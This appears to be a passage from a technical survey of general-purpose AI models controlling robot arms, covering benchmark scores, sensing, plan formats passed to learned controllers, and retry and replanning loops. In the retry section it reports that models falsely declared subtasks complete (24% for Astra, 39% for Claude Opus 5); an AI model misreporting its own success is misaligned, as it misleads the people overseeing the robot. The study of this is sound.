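The gaps are wider on individual tasks. Astra arranged digits into the largest possible number in 60% of trials and solved an equation with number blocks in 40%, while the best public policies succeeded in 4.7% and 0%. But it built a tower in 2% of trials and never inserted the tubes into their rack, while the best policies on those tasks succeeded in 78.7% and 59.3%. In one recorded trial, Astra knocked over the tower while reaching for the next block. Strong understanding and weak movement do not fully explain these results, since Astra also succeeded in 60% of trials at pushing a T-shaped block, where no public policy exceeded 0.7%.

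Astra and the trained policies did not have the same information. The trained policies never received the task recipes, which contain details such as the 10 cm height required when picking up an object. Astra's note for its final lift of the scissors includes that height. But developers can usually train their policies on demonstrations of a benchmark's tasks, and Astra had no demonstrations in the main test.

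Giving Astra one demonstration did not help. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 340 scenes from 34 tasks, with and without an example of the same task in a different layout. Its success rate was 22.9% without a demonstration, 17.9% with images and gripper poses, and 12.9% with a written description. Adding the images and poses turned 31 failures into successes and 48 successes into failures, a difference that could be due to chance. The written description turned 18 failures into successes and 52 successes into failures, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

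Other teams have found the opposite. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave Astra demonstrations for five tasks from LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered scenes, and ran 50 trials per setting. The success rate rose from 64% to 78% with written steps, and to 86% with written steps, video frames and recorded movements together. It fell to 46% with only the first and last frames of the demonstration.

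Written steps may have helped in one study and hurt in the other because the examples differed in how closely they matched the new scene. The format of the demonstration clearly matters too, but it cannot explain the opposite results. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a report by several research groups, supports the importance of this match. Its team had Astra study a benchmark's training demonstrations before the test and save notes, reference movements and small helper programs. This raised success on four humanoid robot tasks from 70.8% to 90.8%, but across benchmarks the benefit shrank as the test tasks became less similar to the training data.

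### How much the setup held the model back

Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether Astra failed because it understood physics poorly or because the interface left something out. Later experiments used the same model with a different interface.

Missing depth information accounts for some failures. On four LIBERO-Plus tasks, with 40 trials per setting, Zhou and colleagues measured 47.5% success with colour images alone. Adding the cameras' positions and optical settings raised it to 60.0%, and an exact depth map raised it to 67.5%. Touch made a larger difference. On five tasks that depend on contact, such as inserting an HDMI plug, success rose from 14% to 50% when the model also received the measured forces as text. It rose to only 30% when the model received the same readings as pictures from the touch sensor. Half of the attempts still failed with the best touch information, so better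 sensing solves only part of the problem.

The memory score depends on what the software keeps in the model's context. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?*, Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang (2026) tested Astra on RoboMME, a set of 16 simulated tasks that no robot can solve from the current image alone. In one, the robot sees containers cover some coloured cubes and then has to pick up the container hiding the green one. The model again chose every gripper pose, but this time its context held the whole episode, with a front-camera frame for every 0.15 seconds of simulated time.

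Astra succeeded in 737 of 800 RoboMME episodes, or 92.1%. The best trained policy on the leaderboard scored 60.8%, and a system in which Astra planned subtasks for a policy trained on the benchmark scored 79.1%. People scored 90.5%, though they chose from a list of skills that the simulator carried out. The gap between 92.1% and the 38.7% on RoboDojo's memory group suggests that discarding old images lowered the RoboDojo score, but the two benchmarks contain different tasks, so the longer visual record may not account for the whole gap.

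Of the 63 failures, few looked like forgetting, and 46 came from two tasks. In one, the robot must move a cube the way a video shows. Astra pushed the cube as shown, but in 23 episodes it declared the task complete with the gripper still closed, although the benchmark requires it to be open. In the other, the robot must press a button to stop a moving cube on a target. The fingers touched the button by accident in 12 episodes, and Astra pressed it too late in 11. The simulator pauses while the model reasons, so reasoning time cannot have caused the late presses. Jedlicki and colleagues ran each episode once and adjusted their setup while using the test episodes, so the 92.1% success rate may be slightly high.

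The number of steps allowed matters most. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports a test in which Astra could continue for up to ten times RoboDojo's standard limit, with its saved notes and helper programs available. Its success rate reached 81.9%, roughly three times the rate at the standard limit, and precision tasks improved most. Many failures at the standard limit therefore happened because the model ran out of steps while it was still correcting itself.

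Extra steps are much less useful outside simulation, where repeated failed insertions don't damage the tube. When the same team moved to eight configurations of real robots, Astra could no longer easily succeed more often by taking more steps, because of safety constraints, mechanical limits and the need to act in real time.

### Who leads the leaderboards

Astra was first on RoboDojo for only a few weeks. *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) lists PyRUA-Lean at 50.35% in a leaderboard snapshot from 24 October 2026. In that system, a language model writes and runs short pieces of code one after another during the episode. By 30 October, according to *HexaShell* (2026), PyRUA-Lean had been passed by Q0-Preview, an agent with no learned policy that was in first place, and GO-3 Nano Preview, which combines an agent with a world action model. *PyRUA-REAL* reports a much higher score, 84.42%, for its own system,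 but that system was not among the leaders on 30 October.

Better software contributed to this rise, along with better models. *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) describes new software built around GPT-6 Astra, the same model Zhang and colleagues had tested, that raised its success rate from 22.48% to 57.74%. Most of these newer agents act through tools or code, so their scores are evidence of what a general-purpose model can do without a learned policy, but weaker evidence of how well it chooses one pose at a time.

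General-purpose models also lead on RoboLab. In early December 2026, a language-model agent called AMP1 was first on NVIDIA's leaderboard, with 86.0%. AMP1 used depth images, unlike the best VLA.

Huxiu's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports that a team under NVIDIA's robotics director Jim Fan tested Astra on the same 120 tasks. Astra's success rate was 66.3% when it generated the robot's actions directly. It was 74.8% when Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, supplied tools and a continuous record of the work, and vague instructions then worked almost as well as standard ones. Neither run is on the leaderboard, but both rates are higher than that of any VLA there. Fan has since said that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is slightly stronger than Astra at controlling robots and that Claude Sonnet 5.5 is better value.

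### On real arms

The first real-robot results for Astra were mostly demonstrations. Williams describes one in which Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, gave Astra a cheap arm, some brushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. By the fifth attempt, its painting was strikingly good. In another early test, Robocurve had Astra pick up and place blocks. Zhang and colleagues point out that each early report used its own interface and a small set of tasks chosen by the testers, which makes the success rates hard to compare. Their own trials on real arms ended early because Astra's movements damaged equipment.

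Yu, Meng and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic test in *LLM4Robot-Bench*. They built 16 household tasks twice, once on a table with two real arms and once in a simulator. They weighed and measured the real objects, then adjusted the simulated friction and softness until the simulated ones behaved the same way. Astra had three attempts at each task in each version, without demonstrations or advice about the tasks.

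| What the task requires | Tasks | Success on real arms | Success in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding an object in a suitable place and aligning it | 5 | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| Also controlling force while contact continues | 7 | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| Also letting go and making contact again to continue | 4 | 0% | 0% |
| All tasks | 16 | 45.8% | 41.7% |

Ten of the 16 tasks had the same number of successes in both versions, and the other six differed by one. A carefully matched simulator can therefore give a fair idea of how Astra will do on a real table, at least for short tasks like these.

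The requirements in the table do not predict every result. Astra never hung a hat on a rack, which only requires a good grip and alignment, but it poured marbles from one cup into another every time. The last group of tasks shows the clearest limit. To unscrew a bottle cap, the gripper has to turn it, let go, rotate back and grip it again. Astra could turn the cap part of the way but never got it off. With the tools from Ge and colleagues' programming agent, the same model unscrewed a bottle cap on a real robot in all three trials. The bottles and robots were different, but the contrast suggests that having to choose every small movement separately is part of the difficulty.

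Other tests on real arms gave similar results. Zhou and colleagues report 40% success without demonstrations. Basic pick-and-place tasks worked reliably, but some tasks with tight constraints failed every time. *LEAP* (Fan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared direct control with a system in which the language model only writes down the conditions a movement must meet, and a solver finds a movement that meets them. On three tasks with five trials each, Astra succeeded five times when it acted directly, and LEAP succeeded 13 times.

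The LEAP team also asked Astra to predict whether 30 recorded movements would succeed, before the robot ran them. Half succeeded, so guessing would have given about 15 correct answers, but Astra gave two. The test is small, but a model that misjudges a movement's outcome this often has to rely on trying it and looking at the result.

### Whether general models will replace trained policies

Some researchers expect general-purpose models to take over robot control completely. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that it is "totally possible" for one large model to be very good at both reasoning and action. Huxiu reports that Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree, thinks OpenAI's next major model, GPT-7, might solve the problem outright.

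The best evidence for letting a general-purpose model choose each motion target is how quickly the results have improved. The success rate on RoboDojo rose from 0.88% with GPT-5.5 to 22.48% with GPT-6 Astra, using the same interface and no robot training specific to the test.

*VLMs are Native Action Models* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary VLMs already have much of the ability to control a robot, but that interfaces have failed to elicit it. For example, a VLM cannot determine which direction a command such as "+6 cm along z" refers to. The paper's software therefore draws the gripper's axes onto the wrist camera's image and gives the distance to the nearest surface ahead. The model then outputs its movement as text, with a direction, a distance in centimetres and a rotation in degrees.

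On six simple tasks with a real arm, such as picking up a cucumber and closing a laptop, the VLM succeeded in 79% of trials on average without any demonstrations. This was about as good as the VLA π0.5 after fine-tuning on 30 demonstrations per task, which averaged 76%. π0.5 averaged 44% with ten demonstrations per task and 97% with 50. On harder tasks, such as hanging a cup on a peg, the VLM generally failed until Yi and colleagues fine-tuned it on robot data. That fine-tuning makes it a VLA by the usual definition, so a general-purpose model could take over robot control and still need robot training.

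Others expect specialised policies to last. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that Astra will not "just take over everything". Shen said the model is slow, reacts poorly to sudden changes, and is too large to run on the robot, which would still need a small local model in case the internet connection fails. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that robots still need trained policies for fast and precise control.

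Trained policies no longer have a clear advantage in precision. In October, PyRUA-Lean, which has no learned policy, succeeded in 38.25% of RoboDojo's precision trials, nearly twice the 20.4% that the best trained policy achieved in September. Progress in simulation may not carry over to tasks on a real arm, such as unscrewing a cap.

The argument from speed is stronger, because most of these tests avoid the problem by pausing the simulation while the model reasons. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* describes a prototype test in which the world keeps moving. In that test, Astra's images were sometimes out of date by the time the arm acted on them. A faster model would reduce this delay, but it would have to be far faster to catch a falling cup.

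The investor Chen Zhe estimated that the largest group of attendees at IROS, a large robotics conference, in September 2026 expected general and specialised models to each keep a role. About a third thought language models would eventually solve everything, and the rest thought general models would never solve physical tasks. These figures are one attendee's impression, reported second-hand by Huxiu. Some teams already combine the two kinds of model. Galbot's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) reports 48% success on part of RoboDojo with Astra and π0.5 together.

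General-purpose models could also change robotics without controlling robots directly. Williams expects researchers to use Astra to produce simulated environments and training data, which would improve the specialised policies too.

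## Choosing what the planner passes to a learned controller

A planner can call a ready-made skill by name. If a trained policy moves the robot instead, the planner has to give the policy a subgoal in a form it has learned to follow. That form limits which subgoals the planner can specify and determines whether a person can check the plan before the robot moves.

Suppose the planner has decided that the dirty blue cup should go into the sink next. With invented numbers, it could pass this on in four ways:

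```
Words:    "put the blue cup in the sink"
Path:     (0.40, 0.30, open)   (0.40, 0.55, closed)  (0.40, 0.30, closed)
          (0.80, 0.35, closed) (0.80, 0.60, open)
Picture:  a generated camera image with the blue cup in the sink
Vector:   [0.13, -1.72, 0.48, 0.91, ...]
```

### Commands in words

*Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) builds its planner and its controller, π0, from the same VLM, the three-billion-parameter PaliGemma. The planner receives the camera images and the user's request and outputs a short command, such as "pick up one slice of bread". It issues a new command every second, or immediately if the user says something.

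To train both parts, the team cut recorded demonstrations into pieces of one to three seconds and labelled each with what the robot was doing. The controller learned to turn a label into movement. The planner had to learn which label fits a request, but the recordings contained no requests such as "Can you get me something sweet?" The team therefore gave another VLM each image with its label ("pick up KitKat") and had it invent a user request that could have led to that step.

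The tests covered clearing a table, making sandwiches and fetching groceries, with 20 trials per task for each method. An evaluator who did not know which method was running judged whether each command fitted the request and the scene. The trained planner's accuracy averaged over 40% higher than that of GPT-4o, a much larger model without robot training. GPT-4o told the robot to pick up new objects while its gripper was full, and once to "pick up bermuda triangle". When an expert typed the commands instead, the same controller made almost no mistakes, so most failures came from planning.

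The team also trained π0 on the invented requests without a separate planner. When asked to clear away only the yellowish things, this version often cleared everything, while the two-part system checked the request again at each step. The comparison depends partly on judgement, because a policy without a planner outputs no commands and the evaluator had to infer its intended action from the arm's movements.

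A planner and a controller can also share one network. In *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025), the VLA first predicts a subtask in words and then an action chunk:

p(actions, subtask | observation, request) = p(subtask | observation, request) × p(actions | observation, subtask)

The last factor does not include the request, so the request affects the movement only through the subtask. If someone says "put the cups away, but be careful with the thin one" and the subtask is "pick up the cup", the warning does not reach the controller.

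Black and colleagues compared several sources of subtasks in mock homes that were not in the training data. π0.5 did best when it chose its own subtasks, even better than when an expert chose them. The second-best version had trained on subtask labels but produced movements directly from the request at run time. A version that had never trained on subtask labels did significantly worse, and using GPT-4 to choose subtasks from a list of common labels gave the worst results. Much of the benefit of subtasks therefore comes from training on them, and it remains even when the robot runs without a plan.

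The paper calls π0.5 end-to-end because one network learns everything. But when π0.5 generates a subtask before acting, it is a plan-and-act system as defined here, because a person can read the subtask.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) uses words at two levels. A planner, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, gives a VLA instructions such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The VLA then writes smaller steps, some as simple as "move the gripper to the left", before it acts. In one recording, a water bottle slipped from a humanoid robot's right hand and landed near its left, and the next written step was to pick it up with the left hand.

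On eight long tasks, the VLA alone made at most 44% progress, while the planner and VLA together often came close to 80%. Three of the tasks required a web search, which is the planner's job, so some of this gap has little to do with breaking tasks into steps. The team also replaced the planner with a general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and kept the VLA. The table shows how often subtasks failed, by cause.

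| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 as planner |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Planner ended the step too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| VLA did not complete the step | 13% | 9% |
| All causes | 44.5% | 22% |

Most of the improvement came from better plans. The unchanged VLA also failed less often, possibly because the better planner gave it instructions that were easier to carry out.

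Language commands work well for open-ended requests and interruptions. When a user told Hi Robot "that's not trash", the robot put the bowl back down. But a short command leaves out most of the geometry. "Put the blue cup in the sink" does not specify where to grip the cup, where in the sink to put it, or which cup to take if there are two blue ones. A longer command can add some of this if the controller was trained on similar commands.

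### A path across the camera image

A path specifies places directly. In *HAMSTER* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a VLM with 13 billion parameters predicts a path for the gripper from one camera image. Each point on the path has a horizontal and a vertical position, given as fractions of the image's width and height, and a gripper state. In the path for the blue cup, the gripper starts above the cup, moves down and closes, lifts the cup, carries it to the right, and opens in the sink. The path shows which cup to pick up even if there are two blue cups on the counter.

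A smaller policy with access to depth measurements turns the path into motor commands. Software can project the gripper's recorded positions into the camera image, so ordinary demonstrations can supply paths and matching movements to train this policy.

The planner can learn from much cheaper data, because a path contains no commands for a particular robot. Software can extract paths from simulations, or from videos by tracking a gripper or a human hand. Li and colleagues trained their planner on 770,000 examples of pointing to places in images, 320,000 simulated paths and 110,000 paths from real robots, none of them from the test environment. Across seven kinds of change to the task or scene, their system's success rate averaged roughly 60%, 20 percentage points higher than OpenVLA's. OpenVLA had no depth measurements, so the path may not account for the whole difference.

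A path like this does not include the angle of the wrist or how hard to grip. It also lacks depth, so when the controller works in three dimensions, software has to give each point the depth of whatever surface is visible at that pixel. The path then lies on the counter and the walls, a problem that *3D HAMSTER* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls the "graffiti effect".

In the example of URAI's pixel conversion, a point 0.80 m from the camera was 0.16 m to the right of its axis. Suppose the gripper should pass through that point in mid-air, but the wall visible at the same pixel is 1.10 m away. The software then places the point 0.22 m to the right of the axis and 0.30 m too far from the camera. This guides the controller towards the wall when it should be lifting the cup.

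3D HAMSTER's planner predicts a depth for every point. The team added a depth encoder to Qwen3-VL, an open VLM, and trained the model on recorded and simulated paths. They checked how often the predicted grasp and release points were both within 5 cm of those in held-out recordings. For the original Qwen3-VL, this happened in 0.7% of cases. Training on paths raised the figure to 27.7% with colour images alone and to 42.6% with the depth encoder. Even with the encoder, most plans miss at least one of the two points by more than 5 cm, so the controller still has a lot to correct.

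The controller receives the scene as a cloud of three-dimensional points, and the software adds the path as extra points. Their colours show the order in which to follow them, and a learned marker distinguishes them from the scene points. Hwang and colleagues tested the same controller with and without a path on 11 simulated tasks. The table gives success rates in percent.

| What the controller received | Unaltered scenes | Everything altered at once | Average over all conditions |
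|---|---|---|---|
| No path | 53.8 | 0.8 | 36.6 |
| 2D path | 49.5 | 7.2 | 38.8 |
| 3D path | 62.9 | 7.2 | 44.8 |

In unaltered scenes, giving the controller a path without depth worked worse than giving it no path. When everything changed at once, adding depth to the path did not help, probably because the planner could no longer find the right object.

The team also compared 3D HAMSTER on a real arm with π0.5, fine-tuned on the same demonstrations. In familiar conditions, π0.5 scored 100% on picking up and placing objects, and 3D HAMSTER scored 90%. Over all conditions, including new wording, positions and lighting, π0.5 averaged 40% and 3D HAMSTER 62%. The scores include partial credit, and each average covers only 25 attempts. For pouring, which depends on the height of the cup, the controller scored 68% with a 3D path, 45% with a 2D path and 50% without a path.

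The improvement requires a depth camera. The planner also uses a single view, so it can go wrong when something blocks that view.

### A picture of the result

A goal image shows the controller what its cameras should see a few seconds later. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) combines such images with words. The model, a five-billion-parameter VLA from Physical Intelligence, accepts the overall task, the current subtask, up to three goal images, and labels for the speed and quality of the movement. During training, the team randomly left out parts of this prompt so that the robot can also run with only some of them.

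A separate image generator with 14 billion parameters produces the pictures. It takes the current camera images and a subtask such as "pick up the blue cup", and predicts what each camera will see when that step is finished. The team trained it on recorded steps, using the last frame of each as the target. The predicted wrist camera image can show how the fingers should hold the handle, which the subtask text doesn't specify.

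The controller learns to use goal images by training on frames from later in the same recording. A quarter of these frames come from the end of the current step, and the rest come from a random moment in the next four seconds. Given a goal image, predicting the movement becomes a problem of inverse dynamics, as in DreamZero. This is much easier than deciding what to do from words, and only 25% of the training examples include goal images. The controller also trains on generated images, because these contain errors that real frames do not.

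The generator makes new pictures every four seconds, or sooner if the subtask changes. This takes 1.25 seconds on four data-centre GPUs, and the robot keeps moving towards the state shown in the old pictures until the new ones are ready.

Goal images helped most when the task reversed what the robot data showed. The data included robots moving food from a fridge to a microwave, but never the other way. Goal images were critical to success when π0.7 had to move food from the microwave to the fridge. Ai and colleagues attribute this to the image generator's training on web data, which lets it generate an image of a result that is missing from the robot recordings.

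Goal images also helped π0.7 fold shirts on a large two-armed robot for which it had no folding data. It succeeded in 80% of trials, compared with 80.6% for ten experienced operators who were also folding shirts with that robot for the first time. On short new tasks, such as scooping rice into a cooker, π0.7 did about equally well with and without goal images.

A picture leaves out whatever cameras cannot show, such as how firmly to hold the cup or whether an opaque cup is full. It also specifies details that do not matter. If the generator draws the clean cup at one end of the shelf, the controller may aim for that spot even though any free space would do. If the picture is wrong, the controller may follow it anyway, as DreamZero did with its wrong video predictions.

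The speed and quality labels affect how the robot carries out a subgoal. They let the team train on poor recordings without teaching the robot to imitate them, much as RECAP's "Advantage" labels do. On a laundry task, the version with these labels kept improving as the team added lower-quality recordings, while a version without them could get worse.

### A vector that people cannot read

A *latent plan* is a vector of numbers that the planner passes to the controller. Its meaning develops during training, so no one has to decide in advance what the plan should contain, as they must with words, paths and pictures. Helix, which the robot maker Figure introduced in 2025, passes such a vector from a slow VLM to a fast policy that runs at 200 hertz. If the VLM produced eight vectors a second, the policy would issue 25 commands for each one.

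For the blue cup, the vector could encode the position of the handle, the direction of the sink and the fact that the cup is dirty. It could also encode a mixture of these that has no name. No single number has to represent "blue" or "sink", and a person who reads 0.13, −1.72 and 0.48 can't tell where the arm will go.

A vector makes it possible to train both parts together. Let θ be the VLM's weights, z the vector and L the error in the robot's actions. A small change in z changes the actions slightly, so the training software can calculate how the VLM should change:

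dL/dθ = dL/dz · dz/dθ

Nobody has to label the correct vector. This calculation fails when the planner chooses a command in words, because the wording can't change gradually from "blue cup" to "white cup". A planner that outputs words therefore usually needs its own training examples, such as the invented requests used to train Hi Robot.

NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025) describes a VLA for humanoid robots that combines a VLM and a diffusion-based action module in this way and trains them within one framework. The VLM accounts for 1.34 billion of the model's 2.2 billion parameters. The paper calls the VLM "System 2" and the action module "System 1", after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's terms for slow and fast thinking. Hi Robot's developers use the same terms for a system whose planner outputs words, so the terms do not indicate whether people can read the plan.

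Helix and GR00T N1 still count as end-to-end systems, because their two parts exchange only internal vectors, even if they run at different speeds.

Without a readable plan, people have fewer ways to find and correct mistakes. If Hi Robot's planner mistakenly outputs "put the white cup in the sink", software can stop the command or a person can replace it. If the planner outputs a vector instead, the first visible sign of the mistake may be the arm reaching for the wrong cup. Engineers also cannot easily tell whether a failure began in the VLM or in the controller, a distinction the Gemini Robotics team made in its table of failures. They cannot replace the VLM with a newer one without retraining, because the new model's vectors would not work with the controller.

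Readable commands also make a robot easier to teach. Ai and colleagues had people talk π0.7 through new tasks, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, one step at a time. They then trained a planner on those spoken steps, without recording any new arm movements. The robot performed the tasks on its own about as well as it had with coaching.

Still, a readable plan is only useful if the controller follows it. When π0 picked up trash instead of the spoon, a log of the commands it received would have contained the correct instruction, even though the movement was wrong.

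### Comparing plans within the same model

The systems above differ in their base models, data and robots, so their scores do not show which kind of plan is best. *VLA-OS* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the base model and training data the same and varies the plan. Each version uses a Qwen2.5 language model with the same image encoders. The planning and acting parts added to this vision-language model are each about 5% of its size.

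The team tested three kinds of plan. The first is a written description with eight fields, including the steps, the next movement, the reasons for it and the coordinates of objects. The second consists of tokens for locations in the image, which mark the objects, the gripper's path and the places to touch. The third is a goal image. They also combined planning with acting in three ways:

- The model trains on planning as an extra exercise but acts without making a plan.
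- One model makes a plan and then acts on its internal representation of that plan.
- A planner passes its finished plan to a separate controller, which also receives the camera images and the instruction.

The table gives success rates in percent on LIBERO-Long, a set of ten simulated multi-step tasks with 50 demonstrations each. Without training on planning, the success rate was 66.0%.

| Kind of plan | Planning only in training | One model plans, then acts | Separate planner and controller |
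|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 68.0 | 60.5 | 63.5 |
| Locations in the image | 71.0 | 52.5 | 69.0 |
| Goal image | 72.5 | 67.5 | 71.7 |
| All three | 71.7 | 50.7 | 74.2 |

Goal images did best of the three single plans in every column, and locations beat the written description except when one model planned and then acted. Gao and colleagues also tested planning and acting separately, resetting the scene to the start of each subtask. The separate planner was correct most often with goal images (94%), followed by locations (86%) and written descriptions (81%). Given a correct plan, the controller completed the most subtasks with locations (93%), followed by goal images (90%) and written descriptions (84%).

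Having a single model write a plan before acting mostly made results worse. Such a model may generate around 2,000 plan tokens for 8 action tokens, and mistakes build up along the way. Its action network also has no direct access to the camera images or the instruction, so it is unlikely to detect a mistake. A separate controller receives both and can sometimes correct a slightly wrong plan.

Planning only in training improved results, which agrees with the π0.5 result, and it does not slow the robot down. The best version of this kind, trained on written descriptions and goal images, reached 73.3%, almost as high as the best separate planner. On five other sets of tasks, including folding cloth and assembling furniture, both designs beat the version without planning by about 1 to 8 percentage points and stayed within 2 points of each other.

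The paper concludes that separate planners handle altered scenes best, but its evidence is weak. All three designs nearly always failed, with success rates of 7.4% with a separate planner, 6.2% with planning and acting in one model, and 6.1% without planning. Both planning designs also forgot old tasks faster than the design without planning when they learned new ones in sequence.

These results are weak evidence against short commands in words. The written descriptions were far longer than "pick up the blue cup", and they were the slowest plans to produce because they were generated one token at a time. LIBERO's instructions are also simple and never change during a task, so the tests did not include the interruptions and unusual requests for which Hi Robot's planner was most useful. All the models were trained on fewer than 10,000 demonstrations. Gao and colleagues did not test latent plans,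 so the study cannot show whether making a plan readable lowers the success rate.

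## Deciding when to hand over, retry or replan

Suppose a job takes ten steps and the robot completes each one 95% of the time. Its chance of completing all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If it can retry each failed step once, a step fails only when both tries fail, which has a probability of 0.05² = 0.0025. The chance of completing the job rises to 0.9975¹⁰, or about 97.5%.

This assumes that the robot notices every failure and that one failure does not make the next more likely. In practice, robots miss many of their failures, and whatever caused the first failure is often still there on the second try. If p is the chance that the first try works, d the chance of noticing a failure and r the chance that a retry works, a step succeeds with probability

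p + (1 − p) · d · r

With p at 0.95 and both d and r at 0.5, each step succeeds 96.25% of the time and the whole job succeeds about 68% of the time. More than three-quarters of the benefit of retrying is lost.

### Why a second try often fails like the first

A VLA may not retry after a missed grasp. If a robot is meant to move a cup to a sink but its gripper closes beside the cup and lifts, the arm's joint angles are close to what they would be if it were carrying the cup. *FoRe* (2026) suggests that this similarity can make the VLA continue towards the sink with an empty gripper. The paper proposes detecting the missed grasp from force readings and switching to a separate policy trained for retries.

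General-purpose models do retry, but with mixed results. In *RoboARCade*, Sharma, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested them on 22 long simulated tasks, each divided into subtasks. The models chose the gripper's targets themselves, using a virtual gripper that they could position in a 3D view before moving the robot. GPT-6 Astra completed 34% of subtasks within one try, 43% within two and 50% after five or more. If each try had an independent 34% chance of success, it would have completed 56% within two tries and 87% within five. Part of the shortfall arises because the percentages include subtasks that Astra never reached.

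Retrying helped when a model had the right approach but missed narrowly, and barely helped when it had misunderstood the scene. After a near miss, Astra's next try succeeded 33% of the time. The older GPT-5.6 Sol repeated a wrong approach in 76% of its retries and recovered from one only 2% of the time. A system should therefore retry with a small correction after a near miss and replan if the approach was wrong.

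Programs can repeat their mistakes exactly. *CarryOn* (2026) describes six attempts to grasp a sauce bottle, all aimed at a height of 66 mm. Every descent jammed at 109 to 113 mm. The system then raised the target to 105 mm in its notes for later trials. Rewriting the program during a trial can correct such an error, but in Naouali and colleagues' tests, successful recoveries took a median of three rewrites.

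Trying again can help. In *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026), when a detector predicts that a VLA is about to fail, the arm moves back towards an earlier position and the same VLA continues from there. This cut failure rates on LIBERO's long tasks by 19 to 48%. Cuts of that size would lower a 39% failure rate to between 20 and 32%. The second try may differ because the arm returns only approximately, because the scene has changed, or because the VLA samples different actions, but the experiments do not separate these causes.

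None of this helps when the system classifies a failed subtask as successful. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, Astra wrongly reported success on 24% of the subtasks it attempted, and Claude Opus 5 did so on 39%.

### A planner and a VLA in one loop

The most detailed study of how to connect a planner to a VLA comes from Google DeepMind. Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, describe systems of this kind as one loop:

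1. The software takes new camera images and may turn them into a text description.
2. It adds them to the planner's memory.
3. The planner, a VLM, issues one instruction, such as "put the banana in the bowl".
4. The VLA acts on that instruction until a stopping condition holds.
5. The loop returns to the first step.

The team tested this loop on three groups of five tasks, using a simulated two-armed robot. Short tasks required one pick-and-place movement, and long tasks required two or three. In reasoning tasks, the instructions described objects indirectly, as in "Put the sourest fruit in the bowl". The team ran 200 trials of each task, each lasting up to two minutes. On a real robot, the team ran five trials of placing three fruits on plates of matching colours.

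| System | Short tasks | Long tasks | Reasoning tasks | Fruits placed by the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best hierarchy | 78.2% | 67.1% | 80.9% | 12 of 15 |
| Naive hierarchy | 69.6% | 40.6% | 66.5% | 9 of 15 |
| VLA alone | 69.6% | 25.3% | 50.9% | 3 of 15 |

All three systems used the same VLA. In the naive hierarchy, the planner received only the current images, answered without extended reasoning and issued a new instruction at fixed intervals. The best hierarchy combined the options that had worked best in separate tests. On short tasks, adding the naive planner made no difference, presumably because the tasks didn't need to be broken into steps.

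In the best simulated system, the planner and the detector for completed steps both received a list from the simulator of which objects were touching, which a real robot lacks. The real robot had only object locations estimated from camera images. It still placed 12 fruits, three more than the naive hierarchy, but that lead is small for five trials.

Hu and colleagues tested each part of the loop by changing one thing at a time in a standard system. Its planner, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on, received images and a description that included contacts, and had a three-step memory. It sent an instruction every eight seconds to a VLA with three billion parameters. The standard system succeeded in 52.4% of trials on long tasks.

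| Change to the standard system | Success on long tasks |
|---|---|
| Flash without reasoning | 47.0% |
| Flash-Lite, a smaller planner, without reasoning | 48.7% |
| Flash-Lite with reasoning | 58.2% |
| Pro, a larger planner, with reasoning | 53.1% |
| VLA with one billion parameters | 41.3% |
| The same small VLA, fine-tuned on simulated demonstrations | 7.5% |
| Planner estimates how long each step will take | 43.5% |
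| Detector ends each step | 57.4% |
| Images without a description | 38.8% |
| Images with a plain description | 35.7% |
| Images with a description based on object locations | 47.9% |

Reasoning helped both planners that could run with or without it, but a larger planner was not reliably better. A larger planner was also no better when the team paired Qwen3-VL planners with π0.5 on three LIBERO tasks. The 4-billion-parameter planner succeeded in 76.0% of trials and the 32-billion-parameter planner in 73.3%. These tasks require little knowledge beyond simple associations, such as ketchup with fries, so a larger planner might still help with tasks that require more, such as using an unfamiliar coffee machine.

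The VLA made a larger difference. Hu and colleagues attribute the larger VLA's advantage to better instruction following. Instruction following also explains why success fell from 73.3% to 32.0% when they replaced π0.5 with a version fine-tuned on a single instruction. A team that fine-tunes a VLA for its own tasks should therefore check that it still follows other instructions before adding a planner.

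The planner's design would still matter with a better VLA. In one experiment, a scripted controller replaced the VLA. It carried out short commands almost perfectly but did nothing if it could not parse the command. With this controller, the full hierarchy succeeded in about 95% of trials on difficult long tasks, while versions with parts removed succeeded less often, some close to 0%.

All of these tests excluded the planner's response time, and nothing in the scenes moved on its own. The results therefore understate the drawbacks of reasoning on a robot that has to wait for the planner.

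### When to stop the VLA

The simplest stopping rule is a timer, which Hu and colleagues recommend setting to four to eight seconds. With much longer intervals, the robot ran out of time on multi-step tasks, while shorter ones added planner calls for little gain. Having the planner predict the duration worked worse than a fixed timer, probably because a VLA takes a different amount of time on each try.

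A success detector stops the VLA when the step is complete. On reasoning tasks, it raised success from 72.6% to 80.9%, matching the best hierarchy with all its other improvements. The detector was a VLM with access to the simulator's contact information, so the team also tested it with deliberate errors. Wrong answers in 10% of checks did not reduce performance, but at higher error rates, false reports of success reduced it sharply.

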